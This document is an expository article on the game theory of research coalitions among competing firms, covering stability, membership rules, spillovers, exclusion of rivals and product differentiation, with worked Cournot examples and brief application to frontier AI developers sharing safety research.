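# Stability and membership of research coalitions among competing firms

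## What a research coalition is and when it is stable

A research coalition is a group of firms that share research results, research costs or both while competing for the same customers. Sharing can save money, because when four firms each pay for the same experiment, three of the payments are wasted. But since the members are rivals, one may prefer to keep some competitor out, and a firm outside may prefer to wait for the results to leak and avoid paying dues. Economists have studied since the 1980s which firms join such groups, which stay outside, and which groups last. Antitrust authorities mostly view these coalitions favorably because buyers often gain, though they worry about admission rules that exclude a rival. The same questions now apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models, which compete for customers but might still pool their research on making those models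 safe.

*Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) describes an example from American high-definition television. In the early 1990s, three research joint ventures (research coalitions set up by contract or as separate legal entities) each wanted the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, to adopt its own transmission system. Zenith worked with AT&T, General Instrument with MIT, and NBC with Philips, Thomson and the Sarnoff laboratory. In 1993, the three ventures merged into a "Grand Alliance" after the Commission strongly urged them to do so. The Commission expected the merger to produce a better format, by combining the best elements of each design, and a faster transition to high-definition television. Zenith, Philips and Thomson continued to compete with one another in selling television sets.

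Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, adds that the members agree to share the costs and results of a project before they undertake it. Buying a licence to a rival's finished invention therefore does not make a firm a member of a coalition.

Three other arrangements look similar to a research coalition. In a merger, one owner takes over the prices and output of all the firms involved, which ends competition between them. In a price cartel, the firms keep their separate owners but agree on a price or hold back output to raise it. Theorists treat these two as nearly the same, and Currarini and Marini (2013), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, treat a cartel that brings no cost savings as formally equivalent to a merger. Members of a research coalition, however, each still choose their own output for their own profit. Yi assumes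 this and rules out any use of the venture as cover for collusion, though real ventures may involve some. A public pledge is looser than any of these arrangements. A company promises everyone that it will, for example, test its products or publish what it finds. Any number of competitors may sign the same pledge without pooling money or results, and a firm that drops out loses no access to anything.

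### Membership first, then the market

Most of the theory uses a two-stage game, which Belleflamme (1998) describes in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*. Firms first decide which coalitions to form. They then compete individually, with costs that depend on those coalitions. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, applied this game to firms that form associations to cut their costs, such as research joint ventures and groups that adopt a common standard. The first stage may produce one coalition, several rival ones or none. In 1988, for instance, nine computer companies chose between two alliances that sponsored competing versions of the Unix operating system.

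Theorists solve the game backwards. They first work out what each firm would earn in the market under every possible arrangement of coalitions, then look for arrangements that firms would not change if they foresaw those earnings.

Economists usually model the market stage as quantity competition, or Cournot competition, in which all firms choose their output at the same time and the price settles where buyers take the total. Let the price be *a* minus total output, so that *a* is the price at which buyers stop buying. There are N firms, and firm i makes each unit at a cost of cᵢ. Ferrer, Owen and Valognes use the same set-up, with a different unit cost for each firm.

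An extra unit earns firm i the margin, price minus cᵢ, but it also pushes the price down by one on all the qᵢ units the firm already sells. The firm therefore expands until its output equals its margin. Adding up that condition over all N firms and solving for one of them gives

qᵢ = (a − N·cᵢ + the sum of rivals' costs) / (N + 1)

and, because margin and output are equal, firm i's profit is qᵢ².

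A firm's output rises with its rivals' costs. If one rival's unit cost falls by 1, firm i's output falls by 1/(N + 1), and its profit falls too. If firm i's own cost falls by 1, its output rises by N/(N + 1), N times the size of that drop. But if every firm's cost falls by 1, each firm's output rises by only 1/(N + 1), because the price drops by N/(N + 1) and buyers get most of the saving. Much of a research result's value to a firm therefore depends on rivals not having it. Yi proves that a rival's cost cut also harms a firm under a much wider class of demand and cost curves than the linear ones used here.

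Suppose there are three firms, *a* = 100, and a firm on its own has a unit cost of 40. Joint research lowers each partner's unit cost to 32 if two firms take part and to 28 if all three do. Suppose also that the research itself costs nothing and that none of its results leak.

| Who belongs | Profit of each member | Profit of each firm outside | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 225 | 55 |
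| Two firms | 361 | 121 | 51 |
| All three | 324 | – | 46 |

### When a coalition is stable

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no other firm both wants to enter and can get in. The pair in the table can meet both conditions. Leaving would cut a partner's profit from 361 to 225, so neither leaves. The outsider, the firm in the industry that is not in the coalition, wants to enter because its profit would rise from 121 to 324. But its entry would reduce each partner's profit by 37, so the partners will refuse unless it can pay them.

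If the partners had no right to refuse, the third firm would join, forming an all-firm coalition. That coalition would also be stable, because a firm that left would see its profit fall from 324 to 121. Buyers would pay 46 instead of 51. This difference comes only from the membership rule, since the firms and their technology are the same in both cases.

Under open membership, any firm that accepts the terms may join without the members' consent. Yi models this by having all firms announce an "address" simultaneously, with firms that name the same address forming a coalition. Under exclusive membership, a firm joins only if the members agree. In Yi's version, one firm proposes a coalition, the firms it names answer in turn, and a single refusal defeats the proposal. Disputes over such rules do reach the courts. Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, alleged that the Visa joint venture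 had caused it serious competitive harm by denying it membership, and Visa answered that it was protecting its past investment in the network. Visa's business was payments, but a dispute over admission to a research venture would look much the same.

The two-part test of stability comes from work on price cartels, where firms face different incentives. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and set the price. Cartel members have to hold back output to keep the price up, while outsiders take that price as given and produce as much as they profitably can, so outsiders always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had made the same observation about mergers in 1950, writing that the promoter of a merger gets from every other firm "almost every encouragement,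 in fact, except participation."

A cartel can last because a member that leaves also changes the price, which can make leaving unprofitable. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if a member earns at least as much as it would earn outside the smaller cartel it left behind, and externally stable if an outsider earns at least as much as it would earn inside the enlarged one. They prove that, with a finite number of firms, some cartel always meets both conditions. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds outsiders for as long as the next one would gain by entering. When the process stops, no outsider would gain by entering, and no member would gain by leaving, since the last firm to enter did so because entry raised its profit. If every firm enters, the cartel is externally stable because no outsiders remain.

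In d'Aspremont and colleagues' worked example, with linear demand and rising marginal costs, the stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has four or more firms. With ten firms, a member earns 0.1279 and an outsider 0.1308, in the example's units. A member that left would earn only 0.1275, because the price would fall. An outsider that joined would earn 0.1302, slightly less than it earned outside. The cartel therefore stays at three firms, and it barely raises the price. They also find that no cartel is stable if firms are so small that no single departure affects the price.

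All these comparisons assume that when one member leaves, the others stay together. A coalition is *stand-alone stable* if, under this assumption, no member would gain by leaving to act alone. Ray and Vohra (1999) use two small examples in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* to show how much can depend on this assumption.

Their opening example has three equal Cournot firms in a cartel. Write K for (a − c)², so that by the profit rule each of n competing sellers earns K/(n + 1)². The cartel earns the monopoly profit, K/4, or K/12 for each firm. A firm that left would earn K/9 if the other two stayed together as a single seller. But those two would also earn K/9 in total, or K/18 each if they split it evenly, and either could get K/16 by separating from the other. The pair would therefore break up, leaving three separate firms that each earn K/16. Since this is less than K/12, a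 firm that anticipates the breakup stays in the cartel.

The other example concerns a good that benefits everyone, including those who don't help produce it. Three partners who produce it together get 1 each. If one leaves, it can count on the other two to continue, because they prefer 0.25 each to nothing, and the leaver gets 2 from their work. Currarini and Marini report a similar reversal for a merger of a whole industry with linear demand. The merger is stable if one firm's departure would make the remaining firms split up, but unstable if they would regroup without it.

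When a firm leaves a coalition that only cuts costs, it is fairly safe to assume that the remaining members will stay together. Yi shows that groups of equal size gain by combining, so the remaining members would do worse if they all split up.

### Whether a coalition hurts outsiders or helps them

What d'Aspremont and colleagues found about outsiders depends on what a cartel does, which is to raise the price for everybody who sells. A research coalition that keeps its results to itself works the other way. Its members' costs fall, they expand, the price drops, and a firm whose costs have not changed loses on both price and volume. That is why the outsider in the table goes from 225 to 121 when the other two team up. Yi finds the same in general: when cost-cutting ventures form or combine, buyers gain, firms in other ventures lose, and a member of a large venture earns more than a member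 of a small one. (Even cartels do not always reward the firms outside. Posada finds that when the firms' products differ, the free-riding problem need not emerge.)

But research leaks when engineers change jobs, competitors take products apart, and scientists publish. Katz and Ordover (1990) call it a technological spillover when a firm can use another's research without buying the right to do so, and point out that this leaves firms with too little reason to pay for research. The spillover rate, β, is the share of one firm's research result that reaches firms with which it has no agreement. It ranges from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when those firms learn everything.

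Under the Cournot rule, whether a coalition harms or helps outsiders depends on how much of its cost saving leaks to them. Suppose a coalition of k members lowers each member's unit cost by some amount, and every outsider receives a fraction β of that saving. An outsider gains from its own lower cost and loses from its rivals' lower costs. The two effects cancel when β equals k/(k + 1), and above that threshold the outsider benefits. For the two-member coalition in the table, the threshold is two thirds. The outsider earned 225 before the coalition existed, and would earn 196 if half the saving leaked and about 269 if nine tenths did. For a coalition of ten members, the threshold is above 0.9, so ordinary leakage may reduce the harm from a large coalition of direct rivals without turning it into a benefit.

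These figures leave out the cost of the research. An outsider that benefits from leaked results may still want to join if membership offers enough additional results. It stays outside when those additional results are worth less than a member's dues and duties. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a coalition's results without bearing the costs or duties of membership.

The stability of a research coalition therefore depends on whether it hurts the firms outside it, so that they want to join, or helps them, so that they stay out. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) find the same divide across many economic problems, from output cartels to agreements on public goods. Stable coalitions tend to be small when their growth benefits outsiders and large when it harms them. Even a large coalition may not include every firm, since the members of a cost-cutting coalition often prefer to stop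 admitting rivals before all have joined. For coalitions that help outsiders, Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, finds that when spillovers are high, free-riding makes the all-firm coalition a rare outcome under either membership rule.

The effect of the membership rule depends on whether outsiders benefit from the coalition. In the table, open membership produces the larger coalition and the lower price. But where outsiders benefit, *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) finds that agreements are easier to sustain when membership is exclusive. A regulator that wants wide participation therefore needs to know which case applies before it requires open membership.

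### The frontier AI developers in December 2026

A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States these developers are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI some way behind, and all four keep their strongest models closed. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, and now Amazon in the United States, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level the closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored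 323 and was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores sooner with unreleased models, so the real lag could be greater. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, six to seven months behind the closed models.

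## Why members of a research coalition turn away newcomers

In the three-firm example, the two partners refused the third firm because its entry would have cut each partner's profit from 361 to 324. According to Bloch and Yi, such refusals should be common because a newcomer gets everything the members have pooled, while the members get only what the newcomer brings. Entry therefore lowers the newcomer's costs more than it lowers the members' costs, and all of them sell to the same buyers.

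In one model, each of N identical firms starts with one unit of know-how that no other firm has. Coalition members pool their units, so each member of a k-firm coalition has a unit cost of c₀ − k, compared with c₀ − 1 for a firm on its own. The know-how already exists, sharing it costs nothing, and none of it leaks to outsiders.

Let A stand for a − c₀, the gap between the price at which buyers stop buying and the unit cost of a firm with no know-how at all. The Cournot rule then gives the output of a firm whose coalition has nᵢ members:

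qᵢ = (A + (N + 1)·nᵢ − the sum of squared coalition sizes) / (N + 1)

Each firm's profit is qᵢ², as before. The squared coalition sizes appear because each of the n firms in a coalition has a cost saving of size n, which makes a total of n², and every saving in the industry helps lower the price.

### Eight identical firms

Suppose there are eight firms and A = 50. The prices in the table assume that *a* is 60 and c₀ is 10.

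| Coalitions | Profit of each firm in the largest coalition | Profit of each other firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight firms, each alone | 32.1 | – | 14.7 |
| 5 and 3 | 45.9 | 22.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 and 2 | 50.6 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| 7 and 1 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| All 8 | 41.5 | – | 8.4 |

When six firms form one coalition and two form another, the squared coalition sizes add up to 40. Each of the six produces (50 + 54 − 40)/9, or 64/9, and earns about 50.6. Each of the two produces 28/9 and earns about 9.7. If all eight form one coalition, each produces 58/9 and earns about 41.5. The two would more than quadruple their profit by entering, but each of the six would earn about 9 less, so the six refuse to admit them.

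A member loses from admitting both firms only because the newcomers' costs fall by more than the members' costs. Admission lowers a member's unit cost by 2, which raises its output by 16/9. The other five members' costs also fall by 2 each, which lowers its output by 10/9. The newcomers' costs fall by 6 each, which lowers its output by another 12/9, so its output falls by 6/9 overall. If the newcomers' costs had fallen by only 2 each, the member's output would have risen by 2/9.

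Admitting only one of the two would also reduce the six firms' profit, to 49.0. The firm left out would be hurt most, because it would lose its only partner and face seven stronger rivals.

Yi connects turning away newcomers to what antitrust economists call raising rivals' costs. The members make their rivals less competitive by denying them access to the pool, without restricting their own output.

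Something similar happened in mobile telephony in the 1990s. Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel shared their patents on GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, with one another but not with Philips, Bull and Telia. In 1996 the five had 85 percent of the market for GSM networks and handsets, which *Contractually Stable Alliances* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2014) attributes to this arrangement. The designers of the standard had tried to prevent any one patent holder from blocking it, but *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) reports that the final version contained many patents that no manufacturer could avoid using. A firm without a licence to such a patent cannot lawfully sell the product, whereas an outsider in Yi's model only has higher costs. The five were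 also sharing finished inventions, so the case is better evidence of the motive to exclude than of how joint research works.

### Who joins when every member must agree

Under unanimous consent, any firm named in a proposed coalition can block it by refusing. In Bloch's version, the firm that refused then makes the next proposal. Once every firm named in a proposal has accepted, no firm can ever leave or join the coalition, and the remaining firms continue negotiating without its members.

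*Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) simplifies this procedure by proving that identical firms can be treated as if they took turns announcing coalition sizes. The first firm in line picks a size, that many firms form a coalition, and the next remaining firm does the same. This simplification works as long as firms in earlier coalitions earn more than firms in later ones.

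Yi proves that no more than two coalitions form. The proof relies on two facts. First, a coalition gains whenever its rivals split up, because the rivals' costs rise. Second, a coalition gains by adding a firm that stands alone, up to a size of about (N + 3)/2, where N is the number of firms in the industry. In an industry of eight firms, that limit is five members.

Suppose the eight firms formed an early, a middle and a last coalition. The middle coalition must have at least five members, because otherwise the firm that chose its size could have done better by taking one more firm from the last coalition. The early and last coalitions together must have at least six members, because otherwise the firm that chose the size of the early coalition could have done better by absorbing the whole last coalition, one firm at a time. The three coalitions would then need at least eleven firms, but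 there are only eight. The same contradiction arises for any N.

The opening firm therefore knows that a coalition of k members will face at most one rival coalition, with N − k members. It chooses k to maximize (N + 1)k − k² − (N − k)². As k increases, this expression changes at a rate of N + 1 − 2k + 2(N − k), where the last term reflects the shrinking rival coalition. The rate is zero when k = (3N + 1)/4. For eight firms that is 6.25, so the best whole number is six, which leaves two firms in the rival coalition. The answer does not depend on A, which is why Mauleon and colleagues also get coalitions of six and two in an eight-firm example with A = 42.

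The larger coalition would be even smaller without the rival coalition. If outsiders never formed their own coalition, a coalition would stop growing at five members, who would earn 55.4 each. But three outsiders would earn more by forming a coalition, which would reduce each of the five members' profit to 45.9. Admitting a sixth firm weakens that rival coalition and raises each member's profit to 50.6.

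Bloch proved this result for straight-line demand and cost savings that grow in proportion to membership. Yi extended the two-coalition result to demand curves that get steeper as output rises, and to savings that grow faster than membership. In these cases, either all firms join one coalition or the industry splits into two unequal coalitions, the larger containing more than half of the firms.

### Who joins when anyone may enter

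Under open membership, the result is different for the same firms. If a firm moves from a coalition of m members to one of n members, where n is at least as large as m, its output in the linear model rises by (N − 1)(n + 1 − m)/(N + 1), which is always positive. So whenever there are two or more coalitions, a firm in the smallest wants to join another, and the members of that coalition cannot stop it. In the eight-firm example, a firm that moves from the pair to the six raises its output from 28/9 to 63/9.

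Only the all-firm coalition remains, and it is stand-alone stable. If a firm left this coalition of eight to form a coalition of one, its profit would fall from 41.5 to 1.0.

Yi's proof for more general demand and cost curves splits the move into three stages. First, the moving firm catches up with its new partners, which raises its profit because only its own costs have fallen. Then the firm and its new partners each gain one more unit of know-how, which also raises their profits under Yi's assumptions. Finally, the partners it left lose a unit, which raises the moving firm's profit again.

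The all-firm coalition is stable against a single firm leaving, but a group might still leave together. If six of the eight firms set up a new coalition and the other two did not follow, each of the six would earn 50.6 instead of 41.5. Mauleon and colleagues note that no arrangement under open membership can withstand every such joint move. But the two excluded firms could apply to join the new coalition, so the six would gain little unless they could also change the admission rule.

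Whether a coalition lasts also depends on the rules for leaving it. Bloch treats coalitions as permanent, but Mauleon and colleagues let firms regroup. If every member of a coalition must approve a departure, the coalition of all firms lasts, because any change would make at least one firm worse off and that firm would block it. Any split into two coalitions of unequal size, such as six firms and two, also lasts.

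If a majority can approve a departure, no arrangement lasts in an industry of eight or more firms. The eight-firm example with A = 50 shows how the coalitions keep changing:

- Six of the eight leave the other two behind, and their profit rises from 41.5 to 50.6.
- Five of the six drop the sixth, which raises their profit to 52.2, and the dropped firm joins the pair to make a coalition of three.
- Two of those three defect to the five, which creates a coalition of seven and leaves one firm alone.
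- Six of the seven drop a member, the two lone firms team up, and the industry is back at six and two.

### What exclusion costs

Buyers do best when every firm joins, and so does society, measured by buyers' gains plus firms' profits. To prove this, Yi starts from any division of the firms into coalitions and gives every firm the full pool of know-how while holding outputs fixed, which lowers production costs. Dividing production equally among the firms then cannot raise the total cost. Once the firms compete, they produce more, and each extra unit is worth more to its buyer than it costs to make.

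For four firms and A = 6, requiring unanimous consent produces a coalition of three with one firm outside, and the total gain to society is 21.5 percent lower than if all four had joined. Each member earns 4.84 instead of 4, but the excluded firm's profit falls from 4 to 0.04, and buyers lose 8.88, far more than the members gain. These losses are the economic argument for letting courts order a coalition to admit excluded firms.

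But the 21.5 percent loss is close to the worst case for four firms when all of them still produce. At A = 5 the excluded firm would stop producing, and Yi's example uses a value of A just above that. With A = 50, the same four firms would lose only about 5 percent of the total gain, and the eight firms in the table would lose about 9 percent. The loss from exclusion depends on how large the savings from shared research are compared with the rest of the market.

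Yi shows that members may turn away a newcomer even when they can charge an unlimited admission fee, because the firms' combined profit is sometimes higher when a rival stays outside the coalition.

### When an extra member is worth more

In all these examples, each new member lowers its partners' costs by the same amount. If a newcomer lowered them by much more, the members might want to admit it despite the stronger competition.

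Write S(k) for the cost saving of each member of a k-firm coalition, so that its unit cost is c₀ − S(k). When all N firms belong, each produces (A + S(N))/(N + 1). When one firm stands outside, each member produces (A + 2·S(N − 1) − S(1))/(N + 1). The members therefore gain from admitting the last firm only if

S(N) > 2·S(N − 1) − S(1)

The condition holds only if the last firm nearly doubles everyone's saving. In the linear case with eight firms, S(8) is 8 and the right-hand side is 13, so the condition fails.

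Yi works through several patterns of returns to pooling, meaning how the saving changes as the coalition grows. For eight firms under unanimous consent, and a market large enough for all of them to produce, the results are:

| Unit cost of a member of a k-firm coalition | Coalitions that form |
|---|---|
| c₀ − k | 6 and 2 |
| c₀ − k² | 6 and 2 |
| c₀ − k¹⁰ | All 8 |
| c₀ − eᵏ | All 8 |
| 1/k | 4, 3 and 1 |

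Returns have to rise very steeply with membership for all firms to join. If the saving grows as k², where k is the number of members, doubling the membership quadruples the saving, yet the six members still turn away the two other firms. With k¹⁰, doubling the membership multiplies the saving by 1,024. Every firm then joins in industries of up to 14 firms, but in a very large industry the main coalition would still leave out about 9 percent of firms. With eᵏ, each new member multiplies the saving by about 2.7. This always passes the doubling test, and every firm joins regardless of the industry's size.

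Decreasing returns split the industry further. If a coalition of k firms has a unit cost of 1/k, a second member halves the cost, but an eighth lowers it only from 1/7 to 1/8, which is worth little to the other seven. An industry of eight firms splits into coalitions of four, three and one. In this example, industries of three to seven firms leave one firm outside the coalition, industries of eight to 36 form three coalitions, and a fourth coalition appears only at 37.

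Assuming increasing returns makes sense for research whose pieces are worth little separately, such as the components of a single technical standard. When firms have mostly learned the same things, each newcomer adds less than the one before. Few projects are likely to double every firm's saving when the last firm joins, so in this model a voluntary coalition normally excludes some firms.

### How much depends on the assumptions

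Yi finds the same conflict between the two membership rules when firms set prices instead of quantities, and when their products differ. However, the larger coalition admits more firms as the products become less alike.

The result that open membership brings every firm into the coalition is less robust, because it depends on the firms being identical. Belleflamme gives an example of four firms that benefit unequally from cooperation. One firm's unit cost falls by 1 for each member of its coalition, including itself, and the others' costs fall by 3, 5 and 6. If all four join, the weakest firm can leave and see its own cost rise by 3 while its three rivals' costs rise by 14 in total. In Cournot competition among four firms, a firm's own cost counts four times as much as a rival's, so the firm's loss from its own higher cost (4 × 3 = 12) is smaller than its gain from its rivals' higher costs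 (14). It therefore stays outside even though it is free to join. If the second firm's figure is 2 instead of 3, no arrangement is stable.

The case for open membership also weakens if the members collude, because firms gain by staying outside a cartel that restricts output. For pure output cartels, Yi reports that the all-firm coalition fails under open membership when there are three or more firms, and Bloch finds that it fails under unanimous consent when there are six or more. A regulator that opens a coalition to newcomers therefore has to make sure that the members keep competing.

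The model's assumption that know-how is fixed matters most for the case for open membership. A firm that does more research lowers its own costs and takes sales from its partners, so members would spend less if they set their research budgets together to maximize their joint profit. All firms would share the results under a single coalition, but Yi expects the industry to do less research that way than under several competing coalitions. The opposite could happen if the members' projects strengthened one another. Open admission may also discourage early members from investing if latecomers can collect the results without paying for them.

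Suppose that a share β of each coalition's know-how leaks to the firms outside it, and that seven of the eight firms belong to one coalition. By refusing the eighth firm, each member keeps its output 5(1 − β)/9 higher than if everyone joined. The eighth firm would produce 49(1 − β)/9 more inside the coalition than outside. Both differences shrink as β rises but reach zero only when β = 1, so if leakage alone is added and is less than complete, the seven still refuse the eighth firm and it still wants to enter. Outsiders have a reason to stay away when members must also pay for research, as in Yi's model with spillovers.

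## How product-market rivalry limits the size of the coalition

In the last example, all eight firms sold identical products, and six of them turned the other two away. If buyers saw the products as different, a newcomer with lower costs would take fewer sales from the members, so the members would have less reason to refuse it.

Bloch worked out how much this matters. In the model, the price of a firm's product equals *a*, minus the firm's own output, minus s times the combined output of its rivals. Substitutability, s, runs from 0, when the firms sell in separate markets, to 1, when their products are identical. As before, N identical firms each hold one unit of know-how, and nobody joins a coalition without the members' consent. Yi reports that the larger coalition then has

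k = (3N − 1)/4 + 1/(2s)

firms, or all N if the formula gives more than N. All firms therefore join only if s is at most 2/(N + 1).

The derivation repeats the earlier one. If the firms form coalitions of k and N − k members, the output of a firm in the coalition of k depends on

(2 + (N − 1)s)·k − s·(k² + (N − k)²)

The first part is the firm's benefit from its own lower cost, and the second is the harm from cost savings across the industry. As k increases, the expression changes at a rate of 2 + (N − 1)s − 2sk + 2s(N − k), which is zero at Bloch's k.

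| Substitutability (s) | Three firms | Five firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 6.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 4.17 | 6.42 |
| 0.5 | All 3 | 4.50 | 6.75 |
| 0.3 | All 3 | All 5 | 7.42 |
| 0.25 | All 3 | All 5 | 7.75 |
| 0.2 | All 3 | All 5 | All 8 |
| Highest s at which all join | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The coalition's size must be a whole number, and the best one is the nearest to the formula's value, which makes the limit a little looser. All the firms join if there are eight of them and s is below 2/7 (about 0.29), if there are five and s is below 0.5, or if there are three and their products differ at all.

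To see where the limit comes from, suppose that seven of eight firms have formed a coalition and the eighth applies. On a common scale, a cut of 1 in a member's own unit cost raises its output by 2 + 6s, and a cut of 1 in any other firm's cost lowers its output by s. Admission has three effects on each member:

- Its own cost falls by 1, which adds 2 + 6s.
- Its six partners' costs also fall by 1 each, which takes away 6s.
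- The newcomer's cost falls by 7, which takes away 7s.

With eight firms, the members' total gain is 2 − 7s, which is positive only if s is below 2/7. With N firms, the total is 2 − (N − 1)s, so s must be below 2/(N − 1). This limit falls as the industry grows because the last firm to enter gains access to more know-how, while each member still gains only one unit.

Making the products somewhat different, by halving s from 1 to 0.5, adds only half a firm to the larger coalition, whatever the size of the industry, unless all the firms have already joined. But the members' motive for refusing another firm weakens before the coalition grows much. With eight firms, A = 50 and s = 0.5, seven firms exclude the eighth and earn 115.1 each, compared with 111.2 if they admitted it. The excluded firm earns 45.3 and would gain 66 by joining, more than twice what the seven would lose in total.

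### When firms compete on price

Yi shows that when firms compete by setting prices, as many do, the industry still either unites or splits into two unequal coalitions, but gives no formula for their sizes. Under the same linear demand, price competition makes the larger coalition smaller than the table's figures by (N − 1)s / (4 + 4(N − 2)s), which is always less than a quarter of a firm when products differ. Counting whole firms, an industry of eight then forms a single coalition for s up to about 0.26 instead of 0.29.

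The coalition is smaller because of how the other firms react to a newcomer's lower costs. When firms choose quantities, the others respond to the newcomer's expansion by cutting their output, which supports the price, but when firms choose prices, they respond to the newcomer's price cut by cutting their own prices.

If products are almost identical, price competition also removes much of the reason to share research. Members of a coalition have the same costs, so they undercut one another until the price is close to cost, and buyers receive nearly all the savings.

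### When research is a race

Research can also be a race, in which one firm wins a patent or a market and the others get little. Economists often model this as a contest where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

In *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, Sánchez-Pagés (2007) models contestants who can form groups, pool their spending and divide the prize if they win. Suppose eight firms compete for a prize worth 64. If all eight form one group, none needs to spend anything and each gets 8. If each competes alone, their combined spending equals most of the prize's value, and each has an expected net gain of 1.

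If one firm leaves the group of eight and the other seven stay together, each of the seven can win only a seventh of the prize, and each would rather let its partners pay for the race. Together they spend 1. The firm that left spends 7, has a seven-in-eight chance of winning, and expects a net gain of 49. Every member therefore wants to be the one that leaves. Sánchez-Pagés proves that no group of any size is stable if the remaining members stay together after a departure.

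The all-firm coalition can survive if a departure breaks up the whole group, because the firm that leaves then gets 1 instead of 8. The members must also be able to divide the prize without much conflict. If they have to fight a new contest over it, membership is worth only 1 and no firm has a reason to stay. Esteban and Sákovics (2002) similarly find that, among three contenders, no two gain by forming an alliance if they must later fight each other. Konishi and Pan (2019), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, point out that this result assumes allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. That assumption fits poorly when research partners have different skills.

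Joshi (2008), in *Endogenous formation of coalitions in a model of a race*, reaches a more favorable result. The all-firm coalition is stable there when joining costs little, according to *Endogenous network formation in patent contests* (Marinucci and Vergote, 2009).

But these groups split the prize, so a group of all the firms ends the race. That makes them closer to a cartel than to a research coalition, whose members still compete. Marinucci and Vergote study something closer to a research coalition, in which firms form two-way partnerships that make a patent more valuable to each partner, then compete for it separately. The firm that puts in the most research effort wins. If partnerships are cheap, it is always stable for every firm to be linked to every other. But when a partnership adds a lot of value, there is another stable arrangement, in which some firms are all linked to one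 another and the rest give up the race. If four out of five firms are all linked to one another, the fifth gives up once each link raises the patent's highest possible value by a little over 10 percent.

In *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, Dollinger (2024) distinguishes sharing technology from sharing the prize. Technology partners can compete at lower cost, while allies divide what they win. No alliance is stable without shared technology. When technology is shared, the threat of losing access to it can keep every contestant in one alliance, provided that each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. If effort has a constant unit cost, only the contestants with the best technology spend anything, so the threat has no effect on the rest. An alliance of all contestants is troubling for competition authorities because the technology partnership that includes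 everyone also allows them to stop competing.

### How much to share, and with how many

Members can also limit what they share. *Size of RJVs and Degree of Cooperation in Product Development* (Bourreau, Doğan and Manant, 2010) models a product made of many components, as when carmakers jointly develop a transmission and design the rest of the car separately. Members choose what fraction of the components to develop together and split the cost of developing them equally. Each common component saves money but makes the members' products more alike, so joint development raises s among them.

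These results come from millions of simulations, because the model could not be solved fully on paper. When the number of members was set in advance, larger coalitions developed fewer components together on average. When the share of common components was set in advance, coalitions with a larger share had fewer members on average. Members and common components are both sources of competition, and in each case the firms limited one when the other was high.

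When the firms chose both the size of the coalition and how much to share, the relation reversed, and larger coalitions shared more on average. Additional members make each shared component cheaper, and additional shared components make each new member's contribution more useful. Coalitions also had more members and shared more when product development cost more or the industry had more firms. A coalition that must include every firm, perhaps because a regulator requires it, resembles the case with a fixed number of members, so its members can expect pressure to share less.

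Outsiders do well in this model. Their products remain distinctive while the members' products become more alike, and Bourreau and colleagues find that the members respond to the closer competition by producing less. The members' lower development costs do not hurt outsiders, because the saving is one-time and does not change the cost of making each unit.

Larger groups are also harder to run. Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak (2006), in *Coordination Costs*, cite interviews with participants in 18 government-funded research ventures on car manufacturing technology. One participant complained that members had to schedule meetings a year in advance. In the paper's model, members share all their results, and a given amount of research costs each member more as the group grows.

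If this cost rises in proportion to membership, the coalition as a whole does research no more cheaply than a single firm would, although its members still gain by sharing the expense. In simulations, this reduces the coalition from five members to four in an industry of eight firms, and from 16 to 11 in an industry of 30. The best sizes for society are seven and 23, respectively.

The effect is different in small industries. With five firms, the coalition has three members whether or not coordination is costly. With three firms, coordination costs raise membership from two to three, probably because members do less research, so a newcomer gains less from joining. Falvey and colleagues assume that only one coalition can form. They expect that members would accept more partners, despite the cost of coordinating them, if outsiders could set up a rival coalition.

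Few companies develop frontier AI, so the number of members may matter less to them than the cost of each agreement. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It argues that having few laboratories makes it easier to find partners and notice broken promises, but does not remove the cost of negotiating and verifying each deal, which makes direct cooperation unprofitable in the model.

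### How closely AI products compete

Whether frontier AI developers are above or below Bloch's limit depends on how readily their customers would switch. Suppose that one developer raises its price and the others keep theirs unchanged. In the demand system behind Bloch's formula, rivals pick up a share of the lost sales equal to

(N − 1)s / (1 + (N − 2)s)

and the remaining sales disappear from the market. Economists call the share that goes to a particular rival a diversion ratio. When s is exactly 2/(N + 1), the rivals together pick up two thirds of the lost sales, however many firms there are. Counting whole firms, the limit is 80 percent for five developers and about 74 percent for eight.

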